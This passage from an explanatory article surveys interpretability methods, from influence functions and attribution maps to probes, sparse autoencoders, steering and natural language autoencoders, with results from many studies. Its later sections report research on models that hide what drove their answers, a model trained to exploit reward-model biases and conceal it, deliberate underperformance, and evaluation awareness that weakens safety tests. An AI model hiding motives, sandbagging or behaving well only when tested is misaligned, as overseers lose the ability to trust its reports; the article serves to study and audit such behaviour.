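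However, TCAV answers only the questions a user asks. Someone who never collects pictures of tags will never get a score for tags.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Another approach is to identify the training cases responsible for a prediction. This can be done directly by deleting each case in turn, retraining the model and seeing what changes, but that would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of deleting a case without retraining.

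Let *L*(*z*) be the model's loss (a measure of its error) on training case *z*, and let the gradient ∇*L*(*z*) say how that loss would change with each of the model's weights. *H* is a table of second derivatives that describes how strongly all *n* training cases together hold the weights in place. Then

change in the weights if *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

change in the loss on a test case ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(test) · *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

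If the second number is positive, removing *z* would raise the loss on the test case, so *z* helped the model with that case. If it is negative, *z* made the model do worse on that case.

For example, suppose a model predicts the same length of hospital stay for everyone, the average of its 100 training patients, which is 5 days. One of those patients stayed 104 days. If the loss is half the squared error, *H* is 1 and the gradient for that patient is 5 − 104 = −99, so the formula estimates that removing the patient would change the prediction by −99/100 = −0.99 days. Recomputing the average without the patient gives exactly 4 days, a change of −1 day.

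The estimates are less exact for neural networks, because the derivation assumes training has reached the single best set of weights. For a small image network, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated changes and the actual changes after retraining. Later researchers found that the estimates can be inaccurate for deeper networks.

Koh and Liang also used the method to find the cause of a fault they had created. They had records of 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to the hospital within 30 days. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. A linear model trained on these records misclassified many children in the test set. Its weights didn't reveal why, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. Koh and Liang then ranked the training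 cases by their influence on the model's prediction for one misclassified child. The four children in the training set ranked highest, and each was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next case.

Here the search began with a wrong prediction. A developer can reasonably start there, but a shortcut that works as well in the test data as in the training data produces no wrong predictions to examine. To find it, the evaluator would have to pick a correct prediction and notice something odd about the training cases behind it.

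### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Much of the research that found shortcuts with these methods had looked for shortcuts the researchers already knew about. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues make this point about several earlier studies, including *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which traced language models' mistakes to quirks of their training data. Adebayo's team tested what happens when the person reading the explanations doesn't know what to look for.

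Researchers planted one of three cues in the training images: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Each cue always went with one class. One task was to sort hand X-rays of children into five stages of development, and the researchers added the tag to every X-ray of a child just before puberty. They also planted cues in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they defined a spurious score:

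spurious score = P(the model predicts the cue's class once the cue is added | it predicted another class before)

If a model puts 200 untagged X-rays in other classes and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for a planted cue, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Explanations from the two kinds of model could then be compared in three ways:

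- **Known signal.** Does the spurious model's explanation for a tagged image match an ideal one that highlights only the tag? A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern.** How similar are the two models' explanations for images without the tag? If they are very similar, someone who sees only such images gets no warning.
- **False alarm.** How similar are the two models' explanations for tagged images? If they are very similar, the explanation may suggest a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

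For attribution maps, they used a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
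| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the model relied on it. They mostly failed to highlight the blurred background, even though the model relied on it just as heavily. Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a tag the model relied on, but it also had the highest false alarm score.

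The false alarms are a serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal models' maps for tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Although these models ignored the tag, the similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. *Feature salience* (2026), a more recent study of watermarks and image brightness, makes a similar point in its full title, "Feature salience - not task-informativeness - drives machine learning model explanations". An evaluator who sees a tag highlighted on a map still has to check whether the model uses it.

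The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no warning when the tag was absent, but most of these scores show only weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. The difference may not help anyone, because equally sound networks trained with different seeds can also produce quite different maps, and the measure doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the shortcut.

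Their results for the other two methods were as follows:

- **TCAV** detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not reliance on the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for the spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart.
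- **Influence rankings** for an image with a planted cue contained more training images with the same cue if the model relied on it. This worked for all three cues, including the blur. But the top training images were also more likely to belong to the same class as the test image, which evaluators usually take as a good sign. A spurious model could therefore look more trustworthy than a normal one.

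### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge a dog breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups and told only one group that the model might rely on a shortcut. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

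| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, those who saw an explanation gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, while those who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. People who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, so the images didn't help them tell the models apart. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious model.

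In these experiments, explanations could confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspected, but they did not reliably reveal one that nobody suspected. Participants who had to read the explanations themselves often failed to confirm even a suspected shortcut. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, so a professional team might do better.

Using explanations to confirm a suspected fault is also less valuable than it sounds, because an evaluator who already suspects that a model relies on a tag can test for this without them. Adebayo and colleagues identified which models relied on a spurious cue by adding the cue to inputs and counting how many predictions changed.

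These results don't contradict the experiment with religious posts. An irrelevant word stands out in a list of words, but a blurred background has no edges for a map to highlight, and few people would guess blur from a vague glow around a dog. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, and the work on text that they cite found that success depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

### Information that people can't see

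*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than Adebayo and colleagues had found, and also criticized the three measures. In a test with simple drawn shapes, an attribution map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, almost as high as a perfect map's 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the meaning of a score seems to depend heavily on the pictures. The three types of explanation also use different scales, so it is hard to say which type is best.

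Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a second machine learning model, which I'll call the detector in what follows.

 

1. Train 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without it, each from different starting weights.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train the detector to tell which kind of model an explanation came from.
3. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

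The explainer divergence score is the detector's accuracy in step 3. A score of 0.5 is chance for every type of explanation. The planted cues were a small square, a stripe and noise across the whole image, and the table shows the range of scores across all three.

| Type of explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
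| Influential training examples | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

All the scores were above chance. With the three-dimensional shapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate even on maps for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could use to recognize that the model was faulty.

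Adebayo and colleagues measured whether explanations look different enough to alert a person, and whether people then reject the model. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the explanations contain any information that a program could use. Both studies' findings can be right, because a program can pick up patterns that people miss.

But the shortcut was unknown only in a limited sense, because the detector had learned from 70 models with the same planted cue. The researchers don't report whether a detector trained on squares would recognize a model that relies on stripes. An evaluator who has one finished model and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no such training set. The method also requires training 200 models, which takes little compute for simple shapes but is impractical for a large network.

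A more practical approach is to have a program summarize many explanations in words a person can check. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) do this in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They cut out the parts of recordings that best explain a classifier's decisions, use several audio-language models to describe them, and have a language model list the concepts that recur. In tests on data with planted correlations, the lists reliably exposed shortcuts, such as a classifier's use of laughter to detect applause. The method doesn't require anyone to name laughter in advance, but a person still has to recognize that it is the wrong cue.

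The approach works only if the program can isolate and describe the cue. Adebayo and colleagues tried an older method that divides images into segments and treats each one as a possible concept. It separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### Doctors who see explanations after release

A developer checking a model before release can look at hundreds of explanations, compare them with the right answers and retrain the model. A doctor who uses it afterwards sees one patient at a time and doesn't know the right answer. Some people hope explanations will still help the doctor notice when the model is wrong.

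Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study published in JAMA in 2023. As The Hospitalist reports, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present. They assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The model was a standard one for three of those six patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. Of the participants, 226 also saw explanations.

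According to the trial's registry entry, copied on the website Syfrah, one biased model always gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high probability of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of at least 30, and a third did the same for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. The explanations were heatmaps showing the X-ray regions that most affected the prediction.

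Without AI, participants were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With biased models, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful benefit is possible, but the explanations clearly didn't reverse most of the loss in accuracy. Each biased model was wrong about only one of the three diagnoses. If the whole loss without explanations fell on that diagnosis, accuracy on it dropped by about 34 points.

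Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the explanations to be obviously faulty. The heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, and the researchers expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions. Most of the harm came from participants diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have. The study was an online survey, and doctors might behave differently with real patients.

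A developer could have found the pneumonia bias quite easily before release, without heatmaps, by testing the model on each age group. The model predicted pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over, so its false positive rate in that group was 100%. A doctor looking at the prediction for one 85-year-old can't compare error rates across age groups.

Explanations may add little even when the model is sound. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order. The review rated only eight of its studies,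 about 16%, at low risk of bias.

A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which 1,150 people learned how image classifiers behaved and then tried to predict their decisions. One of the tasks was again to tell huskies from wolves. The researchers showed some participants uninformative explanations to check whether any explanation at all would make people pay more attention. These participants predicted the classifier's decisions less well than those who saw no explanation.

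### Does a readable model help people notice mistakes?

Unlike a heatmap, the formula of a linear model can't misrepresent the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing such a formula helps people catch errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a linear model's help. Some saw the model's weights and others only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation could affect people's answers.

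In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these predictions than people who couldn't. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average and got much the same result.

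The researchers' explanation is that people who are busy reading a formula overlook what is strange about the apartment. Two further experiments support this. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's, those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When an on-screen message flagged an apartment as unusual, seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage.

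The participants were members of the public estimating the price of one apartment at a time, whereas a developer reads the formula to look for faults. The results therefore don't show that a developer would miss the asthma term in a pneumonia model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a short note about an unusual case helped these participants more than the model's full formula did.

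## Methods for inspecting the internal activity of language models

A language model can explain its answer in words, unlike a linear model or an image classifier. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator can read it. But this reasoning may leave out whatever drove the answer, so researchers have built tools for reading a model's activations directly.

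### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model writes its reasoning like any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training makes it more likely to produce text that resembles human writing or leads to a highly rated answer. Text can do both without describing the computation that produced it.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which reasoning models mentioned some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

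A model's final answer can leave out even more than its reasoning trace. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a keyword search found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. These rates depend on how researchers measure them. Two automated ways of marking that study's data gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint in the prompt that affected the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that such a hint slightly biases many sentences in turn. In either case, an evaluator can detect the hint's effect by asking the question with and without it, but must first think of that hint.

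A white-box audit is an evaluation that inspects or alters a model's activations or weights. For each token, every layer computes a list of activations, *h*, that is often thousands of numbers long. The table below compares four ways of working with *h*.

| Method | What it needs | What it shows | Causal evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labeled examples of one concept | Information about the concept is present | No |
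| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations, no labels | Which learned features are active | Only if someone then changes a feature |
| Steering | A direction to add or suppress | Changing the activations changes the output | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two further copies of the model, trained together | A text from which a program can roughly rebuild the activations | Only if someone edits the text and steers with the result |

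### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. TCAV, the test for concepts such as stripes, starts by training one. To build a probe for harmful requests, a developer labels prompts as harmful or harmless, records *h* for each at one layer, and finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* for which this formula best matches the labels:

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

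The developer then tests the probe on new prompts, preferably of a kind absent from training. The probe's weights *w* define a direction, as TCAV's concept vector does, and *w*·*h* measures how far the activations *h* point that way. An even simpler method, difference-in-means, finds the direction by subtracting the average *h* for harmless prompts from the average *h* for harmful ones.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. The probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in prompts with jailbreaks they had not been trained on, and took very little compute to run.

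A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. Suppose a language model decides on loans and writes the letters to applicants. Its activations will probably encode each applicant's sex, because the letters use "Mr" or "Ms". A probe for sex would then be accurate whether or not sex affects the loan decision. A matched-pair test that changes only the applicant's sex would show whether it does.

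Probes can also stop working when a developer continues to train the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps, although the information was still in the model. A simple realignment that needed no new labels restored them. A developer who relies on a probe should therefore recheck it after every update.

### A million transcripts

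As with the screening model, a low base rate can make even a very accurate probe hard to use. Suppose a probe catches 99% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The developer runs it on a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad transcripts | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 good transcripts | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only about 1% of the 10,098 flagged transcripts are bad. Reading them all at five minutes each would take over 800 hours. If the developer reads a random 100, the chance of finding no bad transcripts is more than one in three.

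The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the flags to be right. The developer would need to test the probe on about 30,000 known good transcripts to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%, even if the probe raised no false alarms.

A second check on the flagged transcripts helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. With the same error rates as the probe, it would leave 98 bad transcripts and about 100 good ones. If it tends to make mistakes on the same transcripts as the probe, it will remove far fewer false alarms.

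### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only a concept that someone has already labeled, while a sparse autoencoder is designed to find a model's concepts without a list. Researchers think that language models represent far more concepts than a layer has activations, with each concept as a direction that can overlap with others. As a result, a single activation may respond to several unrelated things.

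Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the usual formulas. The autoencoder turns *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, then tries to rebuild *h* from them:

*z* = σ(*h* *W*<sub>enc</sub> + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*ĥ* = *z* *W*<sub>dec</sub> + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

The function σ sets a feature's strength to zero if it is below a learned threshold. Each row of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction. Training looks for the weights, constants and thresholds that minimize

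loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (number of features with nonzero strength)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. If using one more feature would cut the squared error from 0.10 to 0.07, it is worth using when λ is 0.02 but not when λ is 0.05. The autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used for Gemma 2 have about 131,000 features, of which around ten are active at a time.

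The features come without names, so a person or another language model usually reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a label, such as "baseball", though the label can be wrong.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

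Smith and colleagues found that probes built from about 20 sparse autoencoder features could fit the training data but did clearly worse than ordinary probes on new jailbreaks. They had hoped that probes with few features would do better by avoiding shortcuts. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap with ordinary probes. They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behavior.

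The features did help them find a fault in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets, and a probe could have learned that difference as a shortcut. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could detect shortcuts and poor data about as well.

### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher changes its activations while it is running and observes what it writes. The simplest way is to add a direction *w*, scaled by a chosen strength α:

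new *h* = *h* + α*w*

With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher can set one feature's strength to a chosen value *s* and leave the rest alone. If the feature's current strength is *z*<sub>f</sub> and its direction is *d*<sub>f</sub>, this works out as

new *h* = *h* + (*s* − *z*<sub>f</sub>)*d*<sub>f</sub>

Setting *s* to zero suppresses the feature.

Steering provides causal evidence because it changes only the model's activations and keeps the prompt the same. If adding a "flattery" direction makes a model flatter users, the direction can cause flattery, but the flattery seen without steering may have another cause. A more informative test is to suppress the direction in a case where the model already flatters the user and see whether the flattery disappears. Researchers should also test an equally large change in a random direction, since any large change can disrupt the output.

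*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts. The two tasks were detecting whether a passage contained a concept and steering the model to work the concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

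| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Counting words | 0.91 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
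| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.62 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering the model. The direction that best reveals a concept can therefore have little effect on what the model writes. Counting the words in a passage detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods, so a method can achieve a high AUC on this task without access to activations.

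Jørgensen and Hansen think the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders, partly because the existing feature labels were poor. They relabeled features by matching them with the tags that people put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the best-matched features came close to the LoRA result, but prompting still did better. They also point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow prompts. This comparison matters less to an evaluator than to a developer who wants to control a model, because prompting a model to flatter people doesn't show why it flattered someone without being asked.

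### Natural language autoencoders

A probe returns a number and a sparse autoencoder returns a list of features, but a natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

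- The **verbalizer** receives one token's activations in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
- The **reconstructor** reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activations.

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't train the verbalizer on right answers. They reward it for text from which the reconstructor can rebuild *h*. If the verbalizer writes text *t* and the reconstructor turns it into *R*(*t*), training minimizes

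loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*t*)‖²

The procedure is:

1. Another language model writes summaries of many text snippets. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the snippet's final activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this step, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
2. For a new activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and the reconstructor converts each one back.
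3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that gave the best reconstructions. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to reduce its remaining error.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat over a large collection of text.

The researchers report the share of variation explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. This share was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

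The researchers also checked whether the text became more informative during training. They used five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that was clear from the conversation. Scores rose for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they don't show that the method is better than reading the transcript.

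The verbalizer and reconstructor could also have developed a private code, in which the descriptions meant something different from what a human reader would understand. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

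Another check concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. As the researchers expected, steering a model toward this concept raised the share of transcripts whose descriptions mentioned a test, and steering it away lowered that share.

The researchers also used the descriptions to produce causal evidence. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit rhyme in the description with one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. With enough steering, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and the new rhyme worked about half the time. In a second experiment, the prompt offered a reward for even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing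 "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. This result is stronger because the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the model's original behavior depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### False statements in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often contain false statements. For one text about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the text had not mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them in other ways.

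Those findings concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. A claim that the model was planning to deceive someone is much harder to check, and the same rules of thumb may not apply to it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the training goal. A sentence can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, much as a letter can still arrive if everyone uses the same wrong name for a street. Dingeto tested this on a natural language autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false one. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The share of claims that affect reconstruction is probably higher, because the test misses many of them, but a good reconstruction score clearly doesn't show that each sentence is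 true. In small artificial models, Dingeto also found the private codes that the Anthropic team had looked for and mostly not found.

Newer training methods reduce false claims in natural-language descriptions of activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This substantially raised the share of true claims with little loss elsewhere, but using the same rewards throughout training made the text vague. Longer ordinary training lowered some scores on auditing tasks, even though reconstruction kept improving. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which slowed the growth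 of false claims.

### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the method could help an investigator who didn't know what was wrong with a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers had then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

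An AI agent then investigated the target. It succeeded if it identified the common cause of the target's odd habits, which was that they exploited known biases in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

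The method improved the agents' results, but they still failed in at least 85% of attempts. It helped them connect the habits to a cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. The results also depended on the choice of layer, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the underlying motive. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already been trained on text about the invented study. Some mentions of the study may therefore have come from that training rather than from the activations.

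Results on other comparisons between models are mixed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the method to detect fine-tuning that had made a model misaligned. The method did better than a baseline that used only the model's outputs, but not as well as the best existing methods. In a 2025 auditing game, deliberate underperformance was hard to tell from real inability.

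### Faults that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a model to have one odd habit can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behavior that had arisen naturally. An AI agent looked for surprising answers to prompts, most of them from real users, then edited the prompts to find out what affected the answers. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

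These experiments provided thousands of questions with known answers. A second AI agent read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Some agents had only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

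None of the tools helped. With Gemma 3 as the target, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings tested, which is within noise. Agents from two other model families did no better. The tools' output usually included both the behavior and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

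The agents were not allowed to steer the model or try the edit, because either would have meant running the experiment. The result therefore applies only to reading activations, not to changing them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the model would simply make the edit. They argue that the tools matter most when no clean edit exists, such as when an evaluator wants to know whether an unstated suspicion of being tested changed a model's behavior. The tools' poor performance on the easier questions, where a clean edit exists, suggests they may also do badly on these harder ones.

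These tools might still be useful for suggesting causes that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at the four cases in which the Anthropic team had used descriptions this way. They described each behavior to two older Claude models without revealing its cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that evaluators should ask a language model for possible causes before searching the activations.

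A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so using it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. This is one reason to start with simpler methods. Having a more capable model read the text can also make the autoencoder unnecessary. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer facts such as a writer's native language, and it usually did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the essay, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions.

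### Judging methods by the decisions they improve

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability work by what it allows people to do. The paper defines a finding about a model as actionable if it guides a decision with some purpose beyond interpretability, and ideally the decision leads to a measurable improvement. It rates work on how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it. For example, a specific change to the training data to fix a fault, followed by a test showing that the fault has gone, scores high on both, whereas saying only that a finding "could help with safety" scores low.

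They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not just with each other. By that standard, beating an older sparse autoencoder is not enough to justify using a new one. The linear probes for harmful intent meet this standard better because they performed well on new jailbreaks and require little compute.

Some researchers object that this standard would discourage basic science, since nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is valuable and don't require every paper to have an immediate use. The objection is weaker before a release, when an evaluator has limited time and has to choose which checks to run. A white-box method is worth including if it could change the decision to release, restrict, repair or reject the model and a cheaper test couldn't do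 the same.

Outside evaluators often can't use these methods. Most of them require access to a model's weights or activations, and the developers of the most capable models usually keep those private.

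## What internal inspection has added to release assessments of language models

With each new language model, developers usually publish a system card that describes the tests they ran before release. Since September 2025, Anthropic has included white-box audits in several of its cards. Outsiders can use these cases to examine what a model's activations revealed that its answers had not, and whether the finding changed anyone's judgment of the model.

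Most of the published work concerns evaluation awareness, which undermines a safety test much as a shortcut undermines an accuracy test. If a model behaves well because the prompt looks like a test, it may behave worse with real users, whose prompts lack that cue.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: features that grew during training

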